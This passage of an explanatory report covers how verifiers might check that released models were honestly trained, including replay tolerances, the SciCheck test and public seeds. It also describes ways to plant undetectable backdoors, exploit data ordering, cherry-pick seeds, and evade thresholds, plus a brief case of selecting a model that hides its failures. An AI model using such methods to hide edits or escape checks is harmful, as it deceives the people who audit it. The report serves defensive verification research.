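Producing such proofs is still far too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Their own rounding method took 6 seconds on a comparable task. Another system, VeriLoRA, can prove a LoRA fine-tuning step for models of up to 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but it first converts the calculation to a different kind of arithmetic, so it does not prove what the GPU computed. Peigné-Lefebvre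 and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

They propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and an auditor would later choose which numbers the trainer must prove. Checking 4,605 numbers from a set would almost certainly reveal a deviation that affects 1 percent of them, since the chance of missing it is

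0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only 0.01 percent of the numbers were wrong, the same sample would miss them about 63 percent of the time. Planted edits may alter very few weights, so the auditor might need a much larger sample or have to catch the change through its effect on later results.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, and that a working version could be ready in about three years. Proving one full training step of such a model would take roughly seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so auditors would request full proofs only occasionally. Most of these figures are projections. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol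 if this proved impossible.

The scheme also requires bit-exact deterministic training. When an auditor asks for a proof, the trainer has to recompute the intermediate results and match the hashes it published, so a single rounding difference could make an honest trainer fail.

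## How many honest runs it takes to set a tolerance

A verifier who cannot demand bit-for-bit reproduction has to choose a tolerance. To choose it well, the verifier needs the null distribution, which is the spread of the measured difference when every run is honest. Each honest run of a large model takes about as much compute as the original training, so it is doubtful that anyone can run enough of them to know this spread well enough to accuse a developer of tampering.

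### The check as a hypothesis test

Statisticians would call the check a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the released model is an honest run of the declared recipe. The verifier reduces the comparison to a single number T, the test statistic, such as the distance between two sets of weights, and rejects the model if T exceeds a threshold c. Two probabilities describe how well this works:

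false-alarm rate = P(T > c) when the model is honest

power = P(T > c) when the model contains an edit of size e

The miss rate is one minus the power. Power is meaningful only for a stated edit size, because the same check may detect nearly all edits of 20 percent of the norm but very few of 1 percent.

If T follows a bell curve for honest models, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The verifier then has an even chance of catching an edit that raises T by 2.33 standard deviations, and a 95 percent chance of catching one that raises it by about 4. These figures hold only if the verifier already knows the average and standard deviation, but in practice it must estimate both from honest runs.

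### Ranking the released model among honest runs

A verifier can use ranks to avoid assuming that distances between models follow a bell curve. Suppose the verifier trains n reproductions, which makes n + 1 models including the released one, and calculates each model's average distance to the other n. If the released model is honest and comparable to the rest, each model is equally likely to be the farthest from the others, so the released model has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being farthest.

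The p-value is the chance that an honest model would look at least as unusual as the released one. In this test, with n honest reproductions, it cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), however large the edit. With 25 reproductions the limit is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent needs 99 reproductions, and 0.1 percent needs 999.

Assuming a bell curve reduces the number of runs, at least for a statistic that each run supplies independently, such as a benchmark score. If s is the standard deviation among n honest runs, the threshold for a new run is

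c = average + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The table compares the two approaches. The costs are for a model with 7 billion weights, at the 15,000 hours of A100 GPU time per run that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* quotes from a project that trained ten such models.

| Honest runs | Lowest false-alarm rate from ranks | Threshold for 1% false alarms with a bell curve | A100-hours |
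|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | average + 39 s | 30,000 |
| 3 | 25% | average + 8.0 s | 45,000 |
| 5 | 17% | average + 4.1 s | 75,000 |
| 10 | 9% | average + 3.0 s | 150,000 |
| 25 | 3.8% | average + 2.5 s | 375,000 |
| 99 | 1% | average + 2.4 s | 1,485,000 |

Five or ten runs seem like a good compromise, but they are too few to check whether a bell curve fits. This matters because the threshold lies in the far tail, where a few outliers like those among the fifty Pythia runs would greatly change the false-alarm rate.

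Ninety-nine runs at this size would take up 1,000 GPUs for about two months. Even for the much smaller BERT-Base, 99 runs like those of Sellam and colleagues would take about 171,000 TPU-hours. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that very few organizations could do even one run to check the largest models, even if training were deterministic.

A stricter test also misses more edits. If honest values follow a bell curve, an edit that raises T by three standard deviations will push it above all of 25 honest values about 82 percent of the time, but above all of 99 only about 68 percent of the time.

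### When the released model is not comparable

The rank argument requires an honest released model to be exchangeable with the reproductions, meaning that swapping it with any of them would leave every probability unchanged. Following the same written recipe does not guarantee this. If the developer trained on one type of GPU and the verifier runs all the reproductions on another, the released model may differ from the reproductions slightly more than they differ from each other. A newer library version can change a routine or a default setting. A restart can lose the optimizer's state or the position in the data, or continue the run on a different number of GPUs, which changes the order of additions.

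Such differences matter only if they affect the statistic. *Identically Trained Language Models* reports retraining a one-billion-weight model twice from its original seed, on different hardware and software from the original developer's. All three models then received the same further training and were compared on which harmful prompts they answered. The two reruns correlated at 0.851 with each other, and at 0.839 and 0.842 with the original. The change of hardware and software had no clear effect, but with only two reproductions a rank test could not have produced a p-value below one third.

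A documentation error can cause more divergence than a change of chip. The same researchers tried to reproduce a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, starting from the weights named in its model card. Their result was 4,955 units from the version released by its developer, Ai2, whereas changing the fine-tuning seed moved the weights by only 42.6. Ai2 had actually started from a different checkpoint in the same repository, and when the researchers used that checkpoint, the distance fell to 15.6. Any sensible tolerance would have rejected Ai2's honest release if the check had relied on the model card.

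A verifier can vary the hardware and restarts across the reproductions to cover the conditions the developer might have trained under. However, this widens the null distribution, so larger edits can fall within it.

### A tolerance based on one pair of runs

*Identically Trained Language Models* also includes an unplanned test of a tolerance based on too few runs. The researchers wanted to change how their fine-tuning divided the model among GPUs, and first checked whether the change was harmless. Two runs with identical seeds under the old arrangement ended 6.40 units apart, so the researchers set the limit at 1.25 times that distance. A run under the new arrangement passed narrowly, ending 1.16 times that distance from one old run and 1.249 times that distance from the other.

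They then retrained all twelve models under the new arrangement. Only two lay within 1.25 times the original distance of their counterparts, and the average was 1.40 times. The researchers had intended the limit only for the first check and did not apply it to the twelve, but a verifier who did would have rejected ten honest models. Those models behaved normally, each agreeing with its counterpart about as closely as repeated measurements of one model agree with each other.

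The starting model explains much of the discrepancy. The researchers had measured the original distance on models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network. The ratios were 1.16 to 1.27 for the four pairs built on that network, and 1.53 to 1.61 for four pairs built on another network pre-trained with the same recipe but a different seed. A null distribution measured on one model may therefore be too narrow for another, even one of the same size and design.

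A tolerance on behaviour caused similar trouble. The researchers had decided in advance that their reproduction of Ai2's model should refuse prompts at a rate within 3 percentage points of the original's on each of seven test sets. On one set the gap was 5.2 points, but two of their own models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed were 5.6 points apart on the same set. In a follow-up, they measured the largest gap among three of their own seeds on each set and used it as the tolerance wherever it exceeded 3 points.

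### Cheaper sources of a null distribution

Using smaller models instead assumes that the spread changes with size in a known way. In the same study, the correlation between models with different pre-training seeds was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. These values show no steady trend that a verifier could extrapolate to 70 billion.

Restarting from a late checkpoint keeps the model at full size. If the verifier restarts 90 percent of the way through and finishes the run 99 times, this takes about as much compute as ten full runs. The rank argument applies to the last tenth of training, provided the developer's final stretch is exchangeable with the continuations. This can reveal an edit made after the checkpoint, but the verifier has to assume the checkpoint itself is honest.

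Replaying short segments takes even less compute. Replaying one 50-step segment 99 times takes 4,950 steps, about 6 percent of a run as long as Open-1B's. These replays give a null distribution for that segment only. Applying it to other segments assumes that rounding has the same effect throughout training, but sensitivity to rounding changes as a run proceeds.

Fine-tuning is usually cheap enough to repeat in full, so a checker doesn't need a substitute for full runs. The education start-up that pays for fine-tuning could therefore afford many more honest runs than someone checking a model trained from scratch.

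### What the Multi-Bootstrap estimates

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to draw conclusions from a limited number of training runs. Suppose that 25 models have each answered the same 1,000 questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 questions in the same way.
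3. Average the scores of the drawn models on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and measure how much the averages vary.

Sellam and colleagues prove that, with enough models and test items, the variation in the average score across resamples approximates the error in that average. Resampling both models and test items can change a conclusion. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 models for each, resampling only the models gave a p-value of 0.005 and resampling only the test items gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence of any difference.

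The result describes the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, so it can't serve as a tolerance for individual runs. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A verifier who accepted only models within two standard errors of that average, or 0.4 points, would reject about 70 percent of honest ones. Sellam and colleagues urge caution in comparing their models with a single existing one, since nobody knows how much that model would have varied if its makers had trained it again.

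The method does suit questions about the training recipe, such as how strongly training on the declared data produces an unwanted behaviour on average. A verifier could not estimate that from a single reproduction.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that bases its tolerances on a single honest run. The verifier trains a reference model by the declared recipe and records 15 or 16 statistics of the gradients and weights at each step. A small neural network, the judge model, learns the normal pattern of these statistics and scores the developer's records against it. A run also fails if its gradients are much less consistent in direction than the verifier's.

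The verifier separately replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments and divides each error by how far the weights moved, much as Choi and colleagues do in their replay test. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in replays of the verifier's own run.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They simulated cheating by flipping the signs of some gradients, corrupting some of the data, or skipping the last part of training and inventing the records. Each kind of cheating affected 10, 30 or 50 percent of the gradients, data or steps.

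| Network | Honest runs rejected | All malicious runs accepted | Runs with 10% invented accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of physics data | 0% | 4.4% | 37.8% |
| Image classifier | 4.4% | 5.7% | 46.7% |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images | 0% | 3.7% | 31.1% |

The check rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data. It missed only runs with invented records, most often because none of the ten replays fell in the invented part.

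The replays accounted for nearly all of the result. The researchers also tested the judge alone, tuning it so that fewer than 5 percent of honest runs failed for each verifier in the tuning group. With new verifiers, the rate rose to between 5.2 and 9.6 percent, depending on the network. Most of these false alarms came from one verifier per network, whose only reference run was atypical. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using several reference runs for each judge.

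The replay tolerance also varied between verifiers, from 0.05 to 0.84 for the image classifier. At 0.84, the recorded weights could differ from the recomputed ones by most of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. One partly invented segment passed with an error of 0.58 because that verifier's tolerance was 0.65. A single noisy reference run can therefore cause misses as well as false alarms.

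These error rates apply to heavy tampering. If a developer planted a backdoor within one segment, the ten replays would include that segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time. Checking one submission also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mostly because of the reference run.

### Why related models may still be edited

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gets a null distribution without any retraining, but for a different question, whether two models started from independent random weights. This works because ordinary training treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so a network with its neurons shuffled was just as likely to arise as the original.

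The tester makes copies of one model with the neurons shuffled, then measures how similar the original and each copy are to the other model. If the two models are independent, the original should be no more likely than any copy to rank first. If one model descends from the other, their neurons still correspond, and shuffling destroys the match. The rank argument applies with shuffled copies in place of training runs, so the smallest possible p-value with 99 copies is 0.01.

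Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that matches each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, then tests whether the matches follow the original order. Among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, it identified all 69 pairs of related models, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after its makers copied it from Llama 2. Two 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on the same data, but from different starting weights and in different orders, did not test as related.

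A low p-value here is evidence that the models are related. If a developer trains a model honestly and then fine-tunes it to add a backdoor, the two versions will test as related, just as two clean versions would. An honest reproduction from new random weights, however, counts as independent. Zhu and colleagues state that their tests do not distinguish kinds of relationship, such as a common ancestor and direct descent.

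Shuffling also cannot supply the null distribution that a verifier needs, because a shuffled copy computes exactly the same function as the original and so contains none of the variation that a new training run would add. The tests can still expose a false account of a model's origin. For example, they confirmed that a leaked model called Miqu-70B was not independent of Llama 2 70B. They could also catch a developer who claimed to have trained a model from scratch but had fine-tuned someone else's backdoored model.

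### The experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would start with many honest runs of one training recipe, including the hardware changes and restarts that occur in practice. Researchers would use some of these runs to set the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms. They would then plant edits of different sizes, some after training and some through undeclared data, and have attackers who know how the check works try to evade it. They would publish a curve of the miss rate against the false-alarm rate for each edit size.

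Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more runs than setting the threshold does. If the true rate is 1 percent, a test on 100 honest models will produce no false alarms 37 percent of the time. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the researchers would need to test about 300 honest models without a false alarm. The 99 runs used to set the threshold bring the total to about 400. The edits made after training would add little computation, because the researchers could apply them to copies of the honest models.

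Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but several recent studies contain parts of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replayed a random 1 percent of the updates. They varied how many weights they corrupted and how much data they added, removed or replaced. The check caught nearly all changes to the data that were large enough for effective poisoning. But their proof that honest runs always pass assumes exact replay, so the study does not measure how much honest runs vary.

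*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports detection rates for attacks of different strengths on outsourced fine-tuning, including 97.8 percent when a tenth of the data was poisoned. It argues that rounding is unlikely to cause false alarms, because meaningful tampering with the weights changes the outputs by several orders of magnitude more than rounding does. This argument supports a tolerance for recomputing parts of a run, but not for comparing two complete runs.

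The closest comparison of honest variation with graded edits concerns quantization, which converts finished weights to a lower precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) measures the largest change to any weight, relative to the typical spread of the weights. In honest conversions this ratio never exceeded 2.36. Moving one weight as far as the format allowed gave at least 2.40, so the check could detect even a single edit of that size. But an attacker who chose the weights carefully could change about 4.7 million of them, or 0.43 percent, while keeping the largest change below 0.12. The paper therefore recommends repeating the conversion exactly and comparing hashes.

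That result is why the missing experiment needs attackers who know the threshold. The experiment would be feasible for small networks, since Jordan trained one image classifier 60,000 times for each training length. But for a language model with 7 billion weights, 400 runs would take about 6 million A100-hours.

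## Who chooses the random numbers

The developer chooses the random seed and can try several, but the checks described so far treat the variation between honest runs as noise that nobody controls. Suppose one honest run in 1,000 produces a model with a weakness the developer wants to exploit. A developer who trains with 1,000 different seeds has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one such model, and can publish it and discard the rest. That model came from the declared data, code and settings, and its weights are typical of honest runs, so a tolerance tight enough to reject it would also reject honest developers' models.

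This limits every statistical test. If a test has a false-alarm rate of α, a model picked from N honest runs fails it with probability at most Nα, no matter how the developer chose the model. With ten runs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the developer gets caught at most 1 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if a property appears in a fraction p of honest runs, a developer who tries N seeds has at most an Np chance of finding it. The developer can therefore exploit fairly common quirks, such as a harmful prompt that one rerun answers and another refuses, but is very unlikely to get a chosen response to a chosen trigger phrase, because that behavior may never arise by accident. To get a specific backdoor from random numbers alone, the developer has to construct the numbers instead of trying seeds.

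### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. They define a backdoor as two programs, one that trains the model and produces a secret key, and another that uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

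The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Assuming secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can have such a backdoor if the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. However, it adds components to the network and is not designed to hide them from someone who reads the weights, so a verifier who knows the declared design could notice them.

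A tester who also has the weights and training data is much harder to fool, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to this tester in two kinds of network with one hidden layer. The first, random Fourier features, passes the input through random weights and a cosine, and training adjusts only the output layer. The second replaces the cosine with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In both, the trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that conceals a secret direction. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random numbers would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. This remains true even if the trainer reveals the random numbers, so publishing them after training does not rule out a backdoor.

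Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the Fourier version, outsiders can efficiently find stronger manipulations without the key. Holding the key therefore gives the trainer less power than the proof of undetectability might suggest.

### A backdoor that no test can reliably find

Bogdanov and colleagues drop the assumption that the tester has limited computing power. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models:

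d = ½ ∫ |p(W) − q(W)| dW

Here p and q are the probability densities of the weights W under honest and backdoored training. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of models. Every test amounts to a set of models that it rejects, so

power ≤ false-alarm rate + d

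If d is 0.02 and the verifier accepts a 1 percent false alarm rate, no test can catch more than 3 percent of backdoored models. This cap applies to distances, loss barriers, weight-based detectors and any future test.

The theorem covers networks whose first layer multiplies n input numbers by an m-by-n grid of random weights, where m is much smaller than n. The dishonest trainer changes only how this grid is drawn, and d is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. All later training follows the honest procedure. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so the bound also holds for the finished models.

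This is possible because nearly every random grid of this shape maps some patterns of +1s and −1s to nearly zero, and adding such a pattern to an input barely changes the network's output. Honest models therefore have these patterns too, but finding one in a given grid is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The dishonest trainer draws a pattern and a grid together, so they know a pattern from the start. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal whether the trainer knows a pattern, which is the main difference between the two cases.

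The planted pattern leaves a faint trace in the weights. It lowers the sum of the squared weights in the grid by about m, from an expected value of mn. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the drop is about 100, while the standard deviation of the sum is about 1,414. A verifier who tested this sum at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would catch about 1.2 percent of backdoored models. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do much better than this one as m/n shrinks.

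Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer keeps its random values, drawn from a bell curve, throughout training.
- The later layers have limited distortion, so they neither push nearby points far apart nor squeeze distant points together.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The frozen first layer makes the backdoor undetectable. The limits on distortion and inputs ensure that the trainer can use the pattern and that outsiders cannot find anything nearly as good.

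The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a quite different one that gives almost the same output. The trainer could use this to make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same, but not to choose an arbitrary output or make a language model obey a trigger phrase. An honest developer could use the secret pattern to prove ownership of a model.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on small pictures of clothing, using a network whose first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. A classifier built on the network's outputs was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for linear models. At this size √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee, and they did not calculate the actual distance.

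They also tested how hard the planted patterns are to find in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern produced an output with a size of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods only got the output down to between 0.03 and 0.13. These backdoors were much stronger than those the theorem covers. A tester with unlimited computing power could detect them, but the researchers think it is plausible that no efficient test can.

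### Do these results reach language models?

Ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, do not meet these conditions. Training changes all their layers, including the table of numbers that represents each token, and developers do not usually limit the distortion of later layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive training. Early training is so sensitive that a trainer would probably struggle to predict what network a particular set of starting weights will produce, but nobody has proved that such a backdoor is impossible.

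Several researchers have tried to extend the theory to practical networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, by editing the last layers and adding random noise to hide the edit. On a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the backdoors succeeded more than 93 percent of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

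The proof shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the edited model from the same model with only the noise added. But honest training doesn't end by adding this noise, so a verifier who replays the final steps with a tight tolerance could reject both versions. Such edits therefore mainly threaten people who receive the weights without a training record.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors that use directions a network has already learned. Detecting one requires deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which the paper conjectures is intractable in practice. Choudhary and colleagues also cite a method by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers some language models. That method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even honestly trained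 models must contain scrambled programs under this scheme.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* gives a reason to control the random numbers even without a proven attack on transformers. It proves that poisoned labels alone cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had could rerun the attacker's procedure and learn the rule that activates the backdoor. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, rules that were too hard for the defender to learn were also too hard for the attacker to install.

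The proof assumes that the random numbers do not depend on the backdoor. A public seed would help guarantee this, but the defender would still need examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get.

### Backdoors from the order of the data

The seed usually sets the data order too, and a trainer who controls that order directly can use it to plant a backdoor. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) did this to an image classifier using only genuine, correctly labelled images, by choosing which ones the network received at each step. The trigger worked 91 percent of the time when they had access to the model during training and 68 percent when they did not, although both figures varied widely between runs. A conventional attack with altered images reached 99 percent.

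They also measured how much an attacker could reduce accuracy by reordering whole batches without changing their contents. Image classifiers lost about 11 to 24 percentage points, while a small text classifier lost almost nothing. The effect of batch order therefore depends on the task and the network.

These attackers adjusted the data as training went on, which a trainer who only picks a seed cannot do. There are about 10^213,000 ways to order 50,000 images, but a 32-bit seed can select only about 4.3 billion of them. If the verifier checks that the order follows from a seed, the trainer loses nearly all control over it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard, in which the trainer picks each batch with a cryptographic function whose output the trainer cannot control and others can check.

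### Taking the seed from a public source

Random numbers that have been tampered with can still pass tests for randomness. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that changed one bit in every 64 produced by a random number generator. This undermined a method for certifying that a classifier resists small changes to its inputs. Randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the attack at their default settings. A verifier should therefore recompute the numbers from a known seed.

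Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop a trainer from rigging the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers can generate them together. The last method is safe if at least one server is honest.

Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, but they also let the trainer add a 32-bit number so that developers can run several experiments. The trainer can therefore choose from about 4.3 billion seeds. Even without that number, the trainer could get a new seed by changing one character in the dataset.

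A seed that the trainer cannot predict removes this choice. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a NIST randomness beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine several such sources so that the result is random if any one of them is. This works only if no source can see the others' values before fixing its own.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how auditors can use a beacon to choose samples fairly. They publish a statement S, wait for a later beacon value R, and calculate

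seed = Hash(S ∥ R)

where ∥ means joining S and R end to end. For a training run, S could contain hashes of the data, code and settings, as well as the rule that turns the seed into starting weights and a data order. It should also name the exact beacon value in advance, so that the trainer cannot wait for a convenient one. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses an unpredictable public seed too, so that a trainer cannot pass off a model prepared in advance as new work. It ties the seed to the trainer's identity to discourage theft.

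A public seed would defeat the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. The trainer would receive the first layer at the same time as everyone else and would have to search it for a suitable pattern. That search is infeasible, which is also why the backdoor is protected from outsiders.

The verifier still has to check that the trainer used the seed. Recomputing the starting weights and data order is straightforward if the random number generators produce the same numbers on different hardware, but the finished model is poor evidence that training started from those weights. Honest reruns from the same starting weights can end almost as far apart as unrelated models.

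Step replay is more useful because the verifier can check the first checkpoint against the seed, then check that each replayed step used the right batch and random numbers. Liu and Sharma's protocol assumes that the verifier already has the full starting state. It checks the updates from there but doesn't establish how the trainer chose that state, which a public seed would do.

If step replay allows a tolerance, the trainer can still repeat the run with the same public seed, get a different model each time because of rounding, and publish the most useful one. Every step of the run that produced it could pass replay. Only exact reproduction ties each seed to a single finished model.

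### Discarded runs and restarts

Even with exact reproduction, a trainer can publish several statements, train a model with the seed from each, and reveal only one model. A public register of all statements would expose the missing runs, unless the trainer registered some statements under other names. It would not show why the trainer abandoned those runs, which could be for innocent reasons such as hardware faults or poorly chosen settings. Each extra finished run is expensive for a large model. But if the starting weights or data order already show whether a seed is useful, the trainer can discard bad seeds before training, at almost no cost.

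Restarts like those in Open-1B's training let a trainer try again with less compute than a full rerun. If a restart uses a new seed, the trainer can try several continuations and keep one. In the reinforcement-learning tests of Feng and colleagues, continuations from one checkpoint could differ widely, so a trainer who wanted a model that hid its failures could have picked the one that reported them least often.

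The training program can prevent this by calculating each step's random numbers from the original seed and the step number, so a repeated step always gets the same numbers. This method would also work for reinforcement learning, unlike a seed based on a hash of the dataset.

After a fault, the trainer could still choose which checkpoint to return to, whether to skip a batch and whether to change the learning rate. Developers can set rules for these decisions in the statement S before the seed is known, but they cannot foresee every fault. A verifier would therefore also need a record of each discarded segment and the reason for the restart.

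## What must be published and how much must be replayed

A verifier needs more than a record of restarts to replay part of a training run, and most releases described as open lack even the basic materials. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even an endpoint comparison is possible only for the smaller group of projects that publish their data and recipes. Within that group, only Open-1B clearly supports exact replay of single steps, and Pythia supports replay of longer stretches.

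### What a replay needs

To redo a training step and compare the result, a verifier needs:

- the weights and optimizer state from before the step, and the weights or a hash from after it
- the exact batch
- the settings in force at that step, including any rule for skipping bad batches
- the training code and the version of every library it used
- the number and type of GPUs, and how they divided the batch
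- a record of restarts, showing which checkpoint each stretch of training continued from.

A verifier can replay training from the weights alone only at step 0, when the optimizer's running averages are still empty. From any later step, the verifier also needs the optimizer state. A verifier also needs the rule for skipping batches. Donaghy and colleagues set Open-1B's training program to skip five updates whenever the gradient exceeded a limit, which happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737. A verifier who did not know the rule would apply the ten skipped updates and wrongly conclude that the record was false.

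### What the open releases contain

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for studying how language models change during training, so it published unusually detailed records. *Pythia* (2023) describes a script that rebuilds the exact batch for every step. Each main model has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then 1,000 steps apart. Many of the original training files, which hold the optimizer state, are now public too. *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists them for each checkpoint of one model. A review by the Pythia Paths project, also titled *Pythia*, found that coverage of these files is inconsistent. According to the review, exact continuation of training is unproven until someone replays a step from the files and gets the recorded result.

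Ai2 released its first OLMo with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for rebuilding the data order, according to *OLMo* (2024). For its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 released all intermediate checkpoints and the actual training tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest models in the family on November 30, 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. These models have 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five sizes, according to a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

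Less is certain about the other projects. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, Apertus. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a model from the Marin project, is public on GitHub and Discord, so a verifier may have to collect some of the recipe from a chat service. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) counts LLM360's Amber among the fully open models, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints each from Amber and its sister model Crystal.

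| Release | Confirmed public items | Checkpoint spacing | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Weights, data, exact batches, code, settings, most logs, some optimizer states | 1 to 512 steps at first, then 1,000 | Endpoint comparison; replay of long segments where the optimizer state is complete |
| Olmo 3 | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | Unconfirmed (1,000 steps in the first OLMo) | Endpoint comparison; segment replay if the optimizer state is available |
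| Olmicro | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | About 340 checkpoints per model on average | The same as Olmo 3 |
| Apertus | Weights, data, code | Unconfirmed | Endpoint comparison |
| Marin Snowball | Weights, data, code | Unconfirmed | Endpoint comparison |
| LLM360 Amber | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | At least 20 checkpoints | Endpoint comparison; segment replay if the optimizer state is available |
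| Open-1B | Weights, optimizer states, data, exact batches, code, a hash for every step | 100 steps | All three |

Missing checkpoints can make the real spacing wider than the stated one. Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart but that seven seemed to be missing. A release can also lack the data for one stage. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints, code, settings and logs for its Prelude 9B model in December 2026, but GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the data for the final phase is still to come. Until that data is released, nobody can replay the end of the run, where an undeclared change would have the least time to fade.

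Pythia's logs also give some information about restarts. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares the losses at steps that appear in two parts of the same log. For Pythia-1B, these losses differed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in a 64-bit number. For Pythia-410M, they differed by up to 0.019. The Pythia-1B result suggests that the original cluster could repeat its own steps almost exactly, although equal losses do not prove equal weights. The two smallest Pythia models have no public logs.

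### Attempts to repeat a stretch of training

Ai2 itself reran the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training to offer more frequent early checkpoints, starting from the original step 0 and saving the model every 1,000 steps. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* warns that these checkpoints are not identical to the original run, because training is nondeterministic. They cannot fill the gaps in the original record, since replaying a step between two of them would only check the rerun. But both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so anyone could measure how far the runs had diverged without training anything.

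A more revealing attempt tested which data a Pythia model was trained on. EleutherAI trained one version of each Pythia model on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a copy with the duplicates removed. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the model with 2.8 billion weights because its checkpoints might not match the declared data order. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one researcher tested whether the "deduplicated" version of that model was in fact trained on the standard Pile. The researcher restarted training from the published step 0, once with each dataset, and measured each run's distance from a published checkpoint.

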